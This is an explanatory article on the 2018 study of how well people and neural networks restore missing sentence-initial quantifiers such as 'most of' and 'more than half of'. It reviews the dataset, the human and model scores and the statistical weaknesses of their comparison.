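# Predicting quantifiers from linguistic context: the 2018 study by Pezzelle, Steinert-Threlkeld, Bernardi and Szymanik

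## Quantifiers, the fill-in-the-blank test and the dataset

Quantifiers are words or phrases, such as "some", "most" and "none", that indicate how many members of a group, or what share of them, have some property. In "More than half of the island's breeding birds are endemic" (found nowhere else), the quantifier is "more than half". In *Some of Them Can be Guessed!*, Pezzelle, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2018) replaced the opening phrase of that sentence with a blank. They asked native English speakers and neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, to fill in blanks of this kind, showing them either the sentence alone or the sentence with the ones before and after it. People did slightly better with the extra sentences, while the networks mostly did worse. On single sentences, the networks scored higher than the people.

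Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi worked at the University of Trento in Italy, where their group had been training neural networks to choose quantifiers for pictures. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik worked at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, and both had studied how much computation it takes to check whether a quantified sentence is true. The four presented the paper in Melbourne in July 2018, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

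The Melbourne paper belongs to a larger project. In the Trento doctoral thesis *Learning the Meaning of Quantifiers from Language and Vision*, Pezzelle (2018) asked whether the surrounding language affects which quantifier a speaker chooses, whether quantifiers lie on an ordered mental scale, and whether a network can learn their meaning from visual scenes. The Melbourne paper addresses the first question using only text, so there are no pictures to look at or objects to count.

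### What a quantifier means

Logicians and linguists usually treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. In the bird sentence, set A contains the island's breeding species and set B contains everything endemic to the island. A ∩ B stands for the As that are also Bs, A − B for the As that are not, and bars, as in |A|, for the number of members in a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) uses this notation to give truth conditions, meaning what must be the case for a sentence to be true. For four of the quantifiers in the study they come out as follows:

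- "All of the As are B" is true when A ⊆ B: every A is a B, so |A − B| = 0.
- "Some of the As are B" is true when |A ∩ B| > 0: at least one A is a B.
- "None of the As are B" is true when |A ∩ B| = 0.
- "More than half of the As are B" is true when |A ∩ B| > |A − B|: more As are Bs than are not.

Suppose the island has 20 breeding species and 12 of them are endemic. Since 12 is greater than the remaining 8, "more than half" is true, and so is "some". If all 20 were endemic, "all", "some" and "more than half" would all be true. Several quantifiers are often true of the same facts, but only the one the writer used counts as correct in the test.

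Only the As affect the result. Adding a thousand endemic beetles to the island would not change whether the bird sentence is true. It also doesn't matter that the As are birds. Each quantifier gives the same result for 20 committee members, 12 of whom voted yes. Logicians call this second property topic neutrality, and it creates a problem discussed later.

"Few" and "many" have no fixed cut-off of this kind. The linguist Barbara Partee proposed in 1989 that "many of the As are B" means |A ∩ B| / |A| ≥ k, so the share of As that are B is at least k, and that "few" sets a maximum in the same way. She did not specify either value. Schöller and Franke (2016), in *How many manys?*, tested whether a single k could work everywhere. In one item, Ed arrived hungry and ate many of the 12 muffins on a kitchen table, and participants guessed how many he ate. In the matching version, he arrived full.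 Across 16 such items, with the wording "many of the", the average guess was 67% of the total when the context suggested a high number and 58% when it suggested a low one, a difference that a constant k does not predict.

Schöller and Franke explored the idea that part of the meaning of "many" is the same in every situation, and that this part is a threshold on expectations. Roughly, "many" is true when the number is high enough compared with what people would have predicted beforehand. Their data are compatible with a single threshold, although models with several may fit slightly better. On either view, deciding whether "many" fits requires some idea of what would be normal in the situation, which a neighbouring sentence can provide.

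The encyclopedia's *Notes to Generalized Quantifiers* set the threshold for "most" at one half by default, which makes it equivalent to "more than half", but acknowledge that it often seems to mean a large majority. In *Most, but not more than half, is proportion-dependent*, Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2020) gave people sentences about invented things, stated a percentage, and asked whether the sentence was true. They used the answers to estimate each person's threshold. People's thresholds for "most" differed, but the same variation did not appear for "more than half".

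Writers also use "most" and "more than half" differently. The linguist Stephanie Solt counted American texts that gave an exact percentage alongside either phrase, as Carcassi and Szymanik (2021) report in *‘Most’ vs ‘More Than Half’*. "More than half" went mainly with figures between 50% and 65%, and "most" with figures from 50% to 100%. So a reader who finds "56%" in a sentence has some reason to prefer "more than half", even though both phrases would be true.

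Pezzelle and colleagues divide quantifiers by how much their use depends on this sort of background. They call "few", "many" and "most" proportional quantifiers, whose use depends on a share and often on the topic under discussion. They call "none", "some" and "all" logical quantifiers, whose meaning depends less on the surrounding text. The labels are a little misleading, because "more than half" clearly describes a proportion but has a fixed cut-off. They don't list "more than half", "a few" or "almost all" as examples of either class, though all three are in the test.

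### Why quantifiers are hard to learn from text

Distributional knowledge is what a person or a program can learn about a word from the texts in which it occurs. Texts can reveal a great deal about nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, "endemic" often occurs near "species", "island" and "disease", and a program that tracks these nearby words can work out roughly what sort of word it is from text alone. In slides for an earlier project, *Look, some green circles!*, Sorodoc, Lazaridou and colleagues (2016) remarked that existing models of language and vision represented content words very effectively, but that researchers had given less attention to function words such as "no", "some" and "all" when building them.

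Function words are the small grammatical words that hold a sentence together, and many of them, such as "of", have little meaning to recover. Quantifiers are unusual because they count as function words but "have a rich semantics", as Pezzelle and colleagues write in their conference poster. Their topic neutrality makes that meaning harder to recover from context. "All" means the same thing whether it applies to cats, electrons or natural numbers, so the topic words around it reveal little about it. Its truth conditions concern the sizes of sets, and most sentences do not report the sizes of the sets they are about.

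Text still contains some evidence, because certain quantifiers go with certain wordings and some constrain what can sensibly come next. In "Few of the fans went to the match. They watched it at home instead," "they" naturally means the fans who stayed away. If "few" becomes "a few", the second sentence is odd because "they" now seems to mean the fans who went. Pezzelle and colleagues mention this difference in pronoun reference as one reason to expect context to affect the choice of quantifier. The subject matter of a passage can also make a high or low share likely, but using that evidence requires understanding the passage.

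### The cloze test and the two predictions

A cloze test removes a word from a text and asks the test taker to restore it from what remains. Language teachers use it to assess learners, assuming that filling the gap takes both vocabulary and comprehension. The test usually gets easier as more of the text is shown. Pezzelle and colleagues cite research on language testing in which stronger test takers relied more on the wider text and weaker ones on the words right beside the gap. A test taker who does no better with more context may therefore be relying only on the nearby words.

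*Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) points out that the word "cloze" covers two different procedures. Psychologists normally ask each person to write in a word, then count how often each word comes up. Researchers who test language models have the program score every word in a fixed vocabulary and take the highest-scoring one. The quantifier test is closer to the second procedure, because people and networks both had to choose among the same nine phrases. This makes their scores easier to compare than scores from an open-ended test would be, but it also means that people could not answer "half of" or "several of", even where those might have fitted well.

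The test had two versions. In the one-sentence condition, the test taker saw only the sentence with the blank. The three-sentence condition also included the sentences before and after it.

The researchers predicted that people would do better in the three-sentence condition, and that the gain would be largest for proportional quantifiers, since those depend most on what the passage is about. Their poster cites a contrary claim from Frank Smith's 1971 book on reading, that larger contexts make function words harder to restore. They predicted that the networks would do well on single sentences and worse on longer text. Earlier experiments had shown that such models used nearby words well, and a 2016 test using passages that require broad context had found that they handled longer sequences poorly.

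### How the dataset was built

The researchers needed many real sentences with the quantifier in the same grammatical position. They searched about 3 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) of written English from the British National Corpus, a large collection of web pages called ukWaC, and a 2009 copy of Wikipedia. They took every sentence that opened with one of nine phrases: "none of", "few of", "a few of", "some of", "many of", "more than half of", "most of", "almost all of" and "all of". This gave them around 391,000 sentences.

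Next they replaced each opening phrase with a single placeholder, because the size of the gap would otherwise have revealed some answers: "more than half of" has four words and "some of" has two. They dropped sentences longer than 50 tokens, which left about 369,000, and then dropped any that came just before or after a sentence over that limit. They also excluded cases where the missing quantifier occurred again in the same sentence, and made sure no set of three sentences appeared twice. About 309,000 items remained.

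The items were spread very unevenly across the quantifiers, from 93,801 for "some" down to 1,152 for "more than half". The researchers therefore drew 1,150 items at random for each of the nine quantifiers, 10,350 in all. They used 80% to train the networks, 10% (the validation set) to choose between versions of each network, and 10% for a final test, which works out to 8,280 items for training and 1,035 for each of the other two sets. Each set had equal numbers of the nine quantifiers. They made the one-sentence version by removing the neighbouring sentences from every item.

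That last step is the best feature of the design because it keeps the target sentences identical in both conditions, so a difference in scores cannot come from one condition having easier sentences. The extra context is modest, though. Each sentence is limited to 50 tokens, so the "global" context is never more than about 150 tokens, or a paragraph.

Restricting the test to sentences that open with an "of" phrase also keeps the grammar around the blank similar from item to item and excludes combinations such as "very few" and "only some", where the first word would narrow down the answer. The restriction avoids a well-known ambiguity too. Schöller and Franke note that "many" can also refer to a plain number, as in "Joe eats many burgers", but that this reading does not combine with "of the".

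This limits the dataset's coverage, excluding sentences such as "Few people came" and "She read most of the book". Results from sentence openings may not carry over to quantifiers in the middle of a sentence. Readers see some of the evidence before reaching a gap there, but in the one-sentence condition every clue comes after the blank.

The filters also left two small gaps. The ban on repeating the missing quantifier applied only to the target sentence, so the same phrase could still appear in a neighbouring one. The duplicate check compared all three sentences together, so a stock sentence that appeared on two web pages with different text around it could pass, and could even end up in both the training and test sets. Pezzelle et al. do not report how often either happened, and it may have been rare.

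The most important choice was to use equal numbers of items for each of the nine quantifiers. "Some" was the answer to about 30% of the 309,000 items in the pool, so a program that always answered "some" would have scored about 30%, more than people scored in either condition. With equal numbers, the same program would score 11.1%, or one in nine.

But in the balanced set, "more than half of" is as common as "some of", which is not true of ordinary English. People tend to favour frequent words in ordinary cloze tests, according to earlier research reviewed in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026). People in that research supplied their own words, so it is only a reasonable guess that they would do the same when choosing from a list of nine. If they do, this tendency lowered the human participants' scores on the rarer phrases,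 while the networks had trained on 920 examples of every answer.

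## What people could guess, and from which clues

Pezzelle and colleagues tested how well people could restore the missing phrases by running two surveys, one for each condition, on CrowdFlower, a website that paid people to do small tasks. Both surveys used native English speakers and the same 506 items from the validation set. The nine phrases appeared in alphabetical order, from "a few of" to "some of", so the list did not suggest a ranking from small to large.

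Three people judged each item, for a total of 1,518 judgments per survey. The single-sentence survey had 205 annotators, who averaged about 7 judgments each, and the survey with longer passages had 116, who averaged about 13. The researchers counted an item as correct if at least two of the three people chose the phrase the original writer had used. By this rule, people got 112 of the 506 items right (22.1%) with one sentence and 131 (25.8%) with three.

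### Did the extra sentences help?

People got 131 items right with three sentences and 112 with one. The difference is 19 items, or 3.8 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that broader context is "generally beneficial to the task". They also report that people got 74 items right with three sentences but not with one, so 57 items were right in both surveys and 55 were right only with a single sentence.

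The paper doesn't test whether a gap of this size could be due to chance, but these counts are enough to do so. The standard method for paired results is McNemar's test, which, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, uses only the items where the two results differ. Here the statistic is (74 − 55)² / (74 + 55), or about 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. If context made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten, whereas researchers usually require one in twenty or less.

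The McNemar test has several versions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared them in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and favoured two over the more cautious "exact" version. Those two give p-values a little under 0.10 here and the exact version gives about 0.11, so the choice hardly matters.

These results don't show that context is useless. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about half a point below zero to eight points above it, mostly on the side the researchers predicted. The survey was small for detecting a gain of this size. With this many items changing between conditions, 506 items would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about six points, and the observed gain was smaller.

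The 55 losses deserve more attention than the paper gives them. These are about half of the items that people guessed correctly from one sentence, and other people guessed them wrong when they saw the same sentence with its neighbours. The neighbouring sentences may have misled them, but different groups of three people would also disagree if they all saw the same text. Nobody repeated either survey with new people to measure how much.

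The results for individual quantifiers better fit the prediction that proportional quantifiers would gain most. Accuracy rose notably for "few", "a few", "many" and "most", but not in the same way for "all" and "none". This pattern is promising but needs a larger test, because there were only about 56 items per quantifier.

### What the score measures

Scores of 22% and 26% seem very low, partly because of the scoring rule. Suppose the original phrase is "more than half of" and the three people answer "more than half of", "most of" and "most of". The item counts as wrong because the majority answer is "most of", even though one person found the exact phrase and the other two chose something very close. If the answers are "more than half of", "most of" and "many of", there is no majority answer, so the item also counts as wrong.

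The published score therefore does not measure the share of individual answers that were correct, which could be anywhere between 17% and 51% in the three-sentence survey. It would be 17% if exactly two of the three people were right on every item scored as correct and nobody was right on the others, and 51% if all three were right on every item scored as correct and one person was right on each of the others.

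Voting can raise or lower a score. If each person has a 70% chance of being right on every item, independently of the others, the two-of-three rule gives a score of 78%. If each has a 30% chance, it gives 22%. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests, set the human score on most tasks by taking the majority answer of five workers. People did well on most of those tasks, so voting probably raised their scores there, but it probably lowered them on the quantifier test.

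The rule also changes the chance level. The paper gives 12.4% as chance for people, which is the share of the most common quantifier among the 506 items, as these were not perfectly balanced. Three people would get this score if they all chose that quantifier every time. If they each chose at random from the nine phrases, the probability that at least two of them would be right is 25/729, or 3.4%. The human scores are six to eight times that.

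The researchers also published a table of people's answers in the three-sentence survey. Its entries add up to 309 rather than 506. Most likely, the table includes only items with a majority answer, and the other 197 had none and were counted as errors. If so, the majority answer was right for 131 of the 309 items, or 42%. Random guessing would produce a majority answer for only 31% of items, compared with 61% here, so the text clearly influenced people's answers.

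### Eight kinds of cue

The researchers went through the correctly answered items by hand, looking for features that could have given the answer away. They sorted these cues into eight types:

- Meaning: the reader has to understand the text and reason about it. In one item the original station buildings had served as a source of materials, so "none of" them survive.
- Polarity items: words such as "ever" and "any" are acceptable only with certain quantifiers. "None of these stories have ever been substantiated" is fine, but "some of these stories have ever been substantiated" is not.
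- A contrasting quantifier: "most of" a population died out, "but a select few" did not.
- A supporting quantifier: a web page tells its readers that "many of" them have found something to be true, then offers "some of" the customers' comments.
- Quantity: the sentence contains a number, such as the "56%" in an item about "more than half of" the people in a poll.
- Set phrases: "most of the time" is a familiar expression, so "the time" right after the blank is a strong hint.
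- Lists: "some of their major research areas are" leads into a list of areas.
- Syntax: in "None of these events was serious", the singular verb "was" goes with "none of" but not with the other eight phrases.

These cues differ a lot in strength. The verb "was" points to a single answer, while "ever" fits both "none of" and "few of". They also differ in how much of the sentence a person has to understand. Someone could complete "most of the time" without reading the rest of the sentence, but the station item makes sense only to someone who sees why dismantled buildings would no longer be standing.

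Pezzelle and colleagues report that about 44% of the 112 items people got right from one sentence had some cue besides meaning, compared with 24% of the 74 items people got right only with three sentences. The researchers infer that when a sentence has no easy cue of its own, people need the surrounding text and rely on its meaning.

That is plausible, but the comparison partly guarantees the drop. The 74 items are, by definition, ones that people had failed to guess from the sentence alone. People would already have guessed most items with an obvious cue in the sentence, so fewer of those could be among the 74. A fairer comparison would use all 131 items that people guessed correctly in the three-sentence survey, including the 57 they guessed correctly in both surveys.

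The researchers looked for cues only in items that people got right. If 44% of the wrong items also contained a number, a set phrase or one of the other easy cues, then having such a cue did not help at all. I suspect the cues did help, since some of them nearly give the answer away, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

### The wrong answers

The table of answers also shows which quantifiers people confused. The figures below cover the 309 items that apparently had a majority answer. The quantifiers are listed roughly from small to large.

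| Missing quantifier | Items | Correct | Commonest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36 | 19 | all (12) |
| few | 32 | 9 | some (6) |
| a few | 41 | 7 | some (17) |
| some | 29 | 14 | many (5) |
| many | 32 | 18 | all (7) |
| more than half | 31 | 11 | most (10) |
| most | 43 | 23 | all (8) |
| almost all | 22 | 2 | most (7) |
| all | 43 | 28 | many (5) |

Many of the errors are near misses. People often answered "some" where the original had "a few", and "most" where it had "more than half", and either change might leave the sentence true. Of the 178 wrong majority answers, 114 (64%) were within two places of the right one in this ordering. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other eight phrases, the figure would have been about 42%.

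In the researchers' table, the majority answer was "all" in 12 of the 36 cases where the missing quantifier was "none", even though "all" is the option furthest from "none". These are too many large errors to support their claim that people are "almost always able to grasp the magnitude of the missing quantifier".

People were good at recognising large quantities but much worse at recognising small ones, not just "none". When the missing phrase was "none", "few" or "a few", they chose "many" or something larger in 41 of 109 cases. When the answer was "many" or larger, they chose one of the three small quantifiers in only 4 of 171 cases.

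One likely reason is that removing "none of" often removes the only negative word in the sentence. "None of the buildings survive" becomes "___ the buildings survive", which looks like a positive statement, so "all of" fits. Unless something else in the passage shows that the buildings are gone, readers have no reason to guess "none of". "Few of" is also somewhat negative, and removing it can have the same effect.

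People also seem to have fallen back on familiar phrases. "All", "most", "many" and "some" made up 232 of the 309 majority answers but were correct for only 147 of the items. "More than half" was the majority answer 12 times and was right 11 of those times. These counts may exaggerate the habit, because two people are more likely to agree on a familiar phrase than on an unusual one, and the table leaves out items where nobody agreed.

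### A mental scale of quantifiers

The researchers took the near misses as a sign that people order quantifiers on a mental scale. Pezzelle and Bernardi tested this idea more directly with the cognitive scientist Manuela Piazza in *Probing the Mental Representation of Quantifiers* (2018). They showed 30 Italian speakers 340 scenes, each containing 3 to 20 animals and other objects. Each scene appeared for one second, and then the participant chose one of nine Italian quantifiers to say how many of the objects were animals. The choices included the equivalents of "none", "few", "some", "most" and "all".

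On average, animals made up 1% of the objects when people chose "none", 26% for "few", 44% for "some", 64% for "many", 69% for "most", 80% for "almost all" and 99% for "all". The share of animals predicted the choice better than their number did for every one of the nine quantifiers except "almost none". When there were three animals or fewer, the number also predicted "none" and "few" better.

A second experiment used no pictures. The researchers analysed ratings from 32 people who had judged how similar pairs of quantifiers were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then used a statistical method to arrange the quantifiers so that the distances between them matched the ratings. A single line from small to large accounted for 98.66% of the variation. The small quantifiers were well spaced along it, while "many", "most", "almost all" and "all" were bunched together.

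That bunching fits some of the mistakes in the fill-in-the-blank test, such as "most" for "almost all". It doesn't explain "all" for "none", since people rated those two as highly dissimilar. The tasks also differ, because someone looking at a scene can see the proportion and only has to name it, while someone filling in a blank has to work it out from the passage first. This may also be why Pezzelle, Bernardi and Piazza found no significant link in the picture experiment between how common a quantifier is in Italian and how often people chose it.

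Later work mostly supports an order of quantifiers shared across languages. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Montero, Moskvina and colleagues had 240 people describe pictures of squares and circles in six languages. In most of the languages the order was "a few", "some", "many", "most", although in Catalan the equivalents of "a few" and "some" covered the same range.

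People agree much less about where one quantifier stops and the next begins. *Most quantifiers have many meanings* (Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues, 2024) estimated these cut-offs for 71 English speakers. The cut-off for "few" averaged about 40%, with a standard deviation of around seven percentage points between people. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 63 people tested twice and found that individuals' cut-offs had changed over time, but each person's ordering of the quantifiers had stayed the same.

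Three careful readers could agree that a passage implies a share of about 60% and still choose different quantifiers: "many of", "most of" and "more than half of". Disagreements like this probably account for some of the 197 items without a majority answer.

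## What the neural networks could guess, and whether they beat people

Pezzelle and colleagues trained eight types of network on the fill-in-the-blank test, once with single sentences and once with three-sentence passages. All eight turn each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and combine the vectors into one summary of the text. A final layer converts the summary into nine scores, one for each quantifier, and the highest-scoring quantifier is the network's answer. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct answer and adjusts the network to raise the correct quantifier's score.

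The eight types differ mainly in how they combine the vectors:

- BoW-conc ("BoW" is short for "bag of words") lays the vectors end to end. This keeps each word's position, but the network has to learn separately what a word indicates at every position.
- BoW-sum adds the vectors together, which discards word order entirely.
- fastText, a simple program for sorting texts into categories, also pools its vectors with little regard to order.
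- The convolutional network (CNN) passes small filters over the text. Each filter responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring words, and the network keeps the strongest responses.
- The LSTM reads the text word by word, updating a memory as it goes, and uses the final state of that memory as the summary.
- The bi-LSTM does this in both directions and combines the results.
- Att-LSTM keeps the LSTM's state after every word, gives each state a weight, and adds up the weighted states. This weighting is called attention.
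- AttCon-LSTM sets the weights by comparing each state with a "context vector" learned in training. Despite its name, this vector is the same for every item and has nothing to do with the neighbouring sentences.

Seven of the eight networks used vectors from word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The researchers kept these vectors fixed during training, while the eighth network, fastText, learned its own. Training ran for 50 passes (epochs) through the 8,280 training examples. Because word2vec supplies information only about individual words, each network had to learn from these examples how the words of a whole sentence bear on the choice of quantifier.

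### The scores

The table gives the percentage of items each network got right. Chance is 11.1%.

| Model | One sentence, validation | One sentence, test | Three sentences, validation | Three sentences, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoW-conc | 27.0 | 23.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| BoW-sum | 30.8 | 29.0 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| fastText | 30.5 | 27.1 | 29.7 | 24.5 |
| CNN | 31.0 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 25.7 |
| LSTM | 31.5 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 25.3 |
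| bi-LSTM | 34.1 | 33.7 | 27.9 | 26.5 |
| Att-LSTM | 31.9 | 32.4 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| AttCon-LSTM | 34.3 | 31.9 | 27.4 | 28.8 |
| People | 22.1 | – | 25.8 | – |

Every network scored lower with three sentences than with one on both the validation and test sets. The average drop was about four points on each set. People improved by about as much with three sentences, but the networks' drop is much better established because it recurs across eight designs and two sets of items.

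The size of the fall for any one network is less certain, because each score has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. AttCon-LSTM fell by 6.9 points on the validation set, the largest drop there, but by only 3.1 on the test set. FastText barely changed on validation (30.5% to 29.7%) and lost 2.6 points on test. The CNN had the best three-sentence score on validation, 29.8%, but scored only 25.7% on test, so it's unclear from the table which design handles longer text best.

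Word order seems to have helped the networks surprisingly little. BoW-sum, which can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", came within four points of the best network on single sentences in the validation set. The networks must have learned largely from which words appear in a sentence.

### One network's answers

The researchers published a table of AttCon-LSTM's answers to the 1,035 validation items in the three-sentence condition. The network answered "more than half of" 249 times, although that was the right answer only 115 times. It got 82 of those 115 right (71%). On the other eight quantifiers, it got 202 of 920 items right (22%).

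If the network had given its 249 "more than half" answers at random, about 28 would have been right, so a preference for that answer doesn't explain the 71% by itself. The network was also using cues in the text, probably the vocabulary of polls, surveys and percentages. "Some of" can open a sentence about almost anything, so a network has much less to learn from.

The way the dataset was built may also have helped the network guess "more than half". The researchers used nearly every "more than half" item in the pool, so if two near-identical sentences got past the duplicate check, both almost certainly entered the dataset. The network could then train on one and be evaluated on the other in the validation set. For "some", the chance of drawing both sentences was less than one in 6,000. Checking the dataset for near-identical sentences would show whether this matters.

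People seldom chose "more than half", whereas AttCon-LSTM was biased towards it. Apart from that bias, Pezzelle and colleagues found that the model, like people, often chose a quantifier close in size to the right one. They also note that "few", "a few" and "more than half" were generally hard for people but predictable for the networks, while the opposite was true of "some" and "most".

"More than half" accounts for the network's whole lead over people in this condition. Without that phrase, people were right on between 25% and 27% of items, depending on how many "more than half" items were in their sample, compared with the network's 22%. This isn't a fairer overall score, because leaving out a network's best category is bound to make it look worse. But it shows that the network's overall lead, 27.4% to 25.8%, didn't come from doing slightly better than people with every quantifier.

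### Did the networks beat people?

According to the paper's abstract, the models significantly outperformed humans on single sentences and were only slightly better with three. AttCon-LSTM scored 12 points higher than people on the single-sentence validation set. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on that gap runs from about 8 to 17 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The networks answered all 1,035 validation items and people answered 506 of them, which makes the human score less precise but shouldn't favour either side.

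The evidence that the networks beat people is much weaker when both see three sentences. The CNN scored 29.8%, four points above the human score of 25.8%, but the margin of error on that difference runs from about one point below zero to nearly nine above. The CNN was also the best of eight networks, and picking the top scorer tends to exaggerate the lead. On the test set, which people never saw, five of the eight networks scored below 25.8%.

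The scoring rule also made things harder for people. A network always gives an answer, while people apparently lost 197 of the 506 three-sentence items because no two of them agreed. If the researchers had picked one of the three answers at random for each of those items, and the answers were no better than blind guesses, people would have gained about 22 items and scored 30%, level with the CNN.

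The same calculation isn't possible for single sentences, because the number of split votes is unpublished. The human score still limits how well the average person can have done. If a person has probability *p* of getting an item right, and three people answer independently, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A majority score of 22.1% therefore implies an average individual accuracy between roughly 20% and 31%, allowing for any mixture of easy and hard items. The best networks scored above that range, at 34.3% on validation and 33.7% on test, though perhaps by only three points. With three sentences, the range is 23% to 34%, which includes every network's score except the weakest.

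The quantifier study would have had to justify its choice of human score under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, because that score was neither an average nor the same measure as the models' scores.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that only the networks had practice. They could learn from their training examples that the nine phrases were equally common. In the original pool, "some of" opened 81 times as many sentences as "more than half of", so in ordinary English it would be sensible to avoid guessing the rarer phrase.

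Other researchers have tried to narrow this gap. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave non-expert annotators brief instructions and 20 examples for each of nine language tasks. The annotators averaged 87.1, against 83.9 for the best system of the time. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, performed poorly when Nangia and Bowman trained it on similarly small amounts of task data. For *SuperGLUE* (2019), workers checked their practice answers against the correct ones, and only those who did at least as well as the median went on to the main task. Giving people similar practice on the quantifier test would show how much of the 12-point gap comes from familiarity with the dataset.

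Neural networks had already beaten people at guessing small grammatical words. Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, removed words from children's books and offered ten candidates for each gap. Given only the sentence with the gap, LSTMs chose the right preposition 80% of the time and people 68%. People did better on nouns, with 64% correct against the LSTMs' 54%. Hill and colleagues suggested that several prepositions might be acceptable in the same gap. They also acknowledged that the comparison might have been fairer if the participants had first read the 98 books used for training.

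The single-sentence result still holds, but it is narrower than the abstract implies. Networks trained on this balanced dataset recovered the writer's phrase more often than untrained people did. The networks succeeded at finding patterns in the text, but that doesn't make them better readers than people. The three-sentence scores don't establish whether networks or people did better.

### Did the networks rely more on surface cues?

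Pezzelle and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on wording and grammar than people did, and less on meaning. Of the items that both people and AttCon-LSTM got right, the share with a cue other than meaning, such as a number or a set phrase, was 50% with one sentence and 41% with three. Their poster shows these figures beside 44% and 24% for people.

The single-sentence difference is small. The 44% is a share of the 112 items people got right, and the 50% is a share of those the network also got right. These percentages mean the network succeeded about 1.3 times as often on items with an easy cue as on the others. With so few items, that difference could be due to chance.

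The three-sentence difference looks larger because the two percentages cover different kinds of item. The human 24% covers only the 74 items that people gained with the extra context. The 41% apparently covers everything that both got right, including items people had also guessed from a single sentence. If 44% of those 57 items had an easy cue, the human figure for all 131 correct items would be about 33%, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to 8. The true human figure could be even higher, since items that two separate groups guessed probably had stronger cues than most.

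This analysis leaves out most of the network's correct answers. AttCon-LSTM got about 355 single-sentence items right, but at most 112 could have cue labels, because the researchers only labelled items that people had guessed. Nobody has examined which cues indicated the answer in the other items, of which there are at least 243. Those items are the best place to look for evidence about how the network worked, since many of them contain something the network could use and people couldn't or didn't.

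The conclusion may well be right, but BoW-sum's good scores are better evidence for it than the cue percentages. The scores suggest that following the argument of a passage wasn't necessary.

### Why did more context hurt?

A network given three sentences still receives the middle one in full, so it could in principle ignore the other two and score as well as before. The lower scores therefore mean that training failed to teach the networks when to ignore the extra sentences, not that those sentences were useless.

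The poster's explanation is the models' "inability to handle longer sequences". Pezzelle and Bernardi had worked on this problem two years earlier, when they helped create the LAMBADA test. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected 10,022 passages from novels. People could guess the last word of each passage from the whole passage, but not from the final sentence alone. Every model they tested got less than 1% right. Their LSTM scored 0%, compared with 21.9% on ordinary passages from the same novels.

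LAMBADA passages average only 75 tokens, so length was not the difficulty. Paperno and colleagues had also discarded a passage if any of four simple language models gave its last word a reasonably high probability, and they say that standard language models were bound to fail "by design". The result showed that those models could not use a broad context when the task required it, not that extra text made them worse at something they could already do.

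Hill and colleagues tested that more directly by adding the 20 preceding sentences from the book. This added over 400 words, whereas the quantifier test could add only about 100 tokens. The LSTMs' accuracy hardly changed on prepositions, from 80.2% to 79.1%, and rose on nouns from 54.1% to 56.0%. A simpler model that pooled word vectors fell from 53.5% to 31.5% on prepositions. When a model adds up every word in a passage, the few words that matter make up a smaller share of the total as the passage gets longer. This probably explains BoW-sum's loss on quantifiers too.

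It doesn't explain why the LSTMs did worse with more context. The main difference is that Hill and colleagues' LSTMs learned from 5.5 million words of running text, whereas the quantifier networks learned from 8,280 labelled examples. Adding two sentences to each example can triple the number of words without adding any answers to learn from, so a network can more easily pick up coincidences that mislead it on new items, such as a place name that happens to occur near "few of" in the training set. The small amount of training data therefore seems the most likely main cause. Training on more of the pool would test this, although there are too few examples of "more than half" for a larger balanced set.

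A reviewer suggested that engineering issues could explain part of the fall, and the researchers agreed this was possible. One such issue may be the position of the blank. In the one-sentence condition the blank always comes first, so the word after it, often a strong clue, is always in the same place. When a sentence of varying length is added in front, that place changes from item to item. BoW-conc then has to relearn the clue for every position, and the plain LSTM has to retain it through the whole following sentence before giving an answer. Marking the target sentence, or training first on single sentences and then adding the neighbours, might have made the fall smaller.

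Language models no longer typically struggle with a paragraph of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA without worked examples and 86.4% with a few, against a previous best of 68.0%. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) notes that an estimated 57% of the test passages had appeared in GPT-3's training data, which probably raised its score. By 2026 LAMBADA had become a routine check, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses it as one of three basic language modelling tests.

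Extra text can still lower a model's accuracy, although researchers disagree about why. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell on long inputs even when the model could retrieve all the relevant information and nothing distracting remained. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce a small model's accuracy, but a few sentences contradicting the evidence eliminated most of it. Those inputs are far longer than anything in the quantifier test, but the second finding may still be relevant because a neighbouring sentence often describes a different group with a different quantifier.

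In studies of other small words, context closer to a paragraph in length has had mixed effects. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) tested whether models could identify the sense of "just" in film and television subtitles. Adding context lowered accuracy by five points on average. The largest model gained ten points but remained at chance. But in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), preceding utterances helped models distinguish the senses of modal verbs such as "must".

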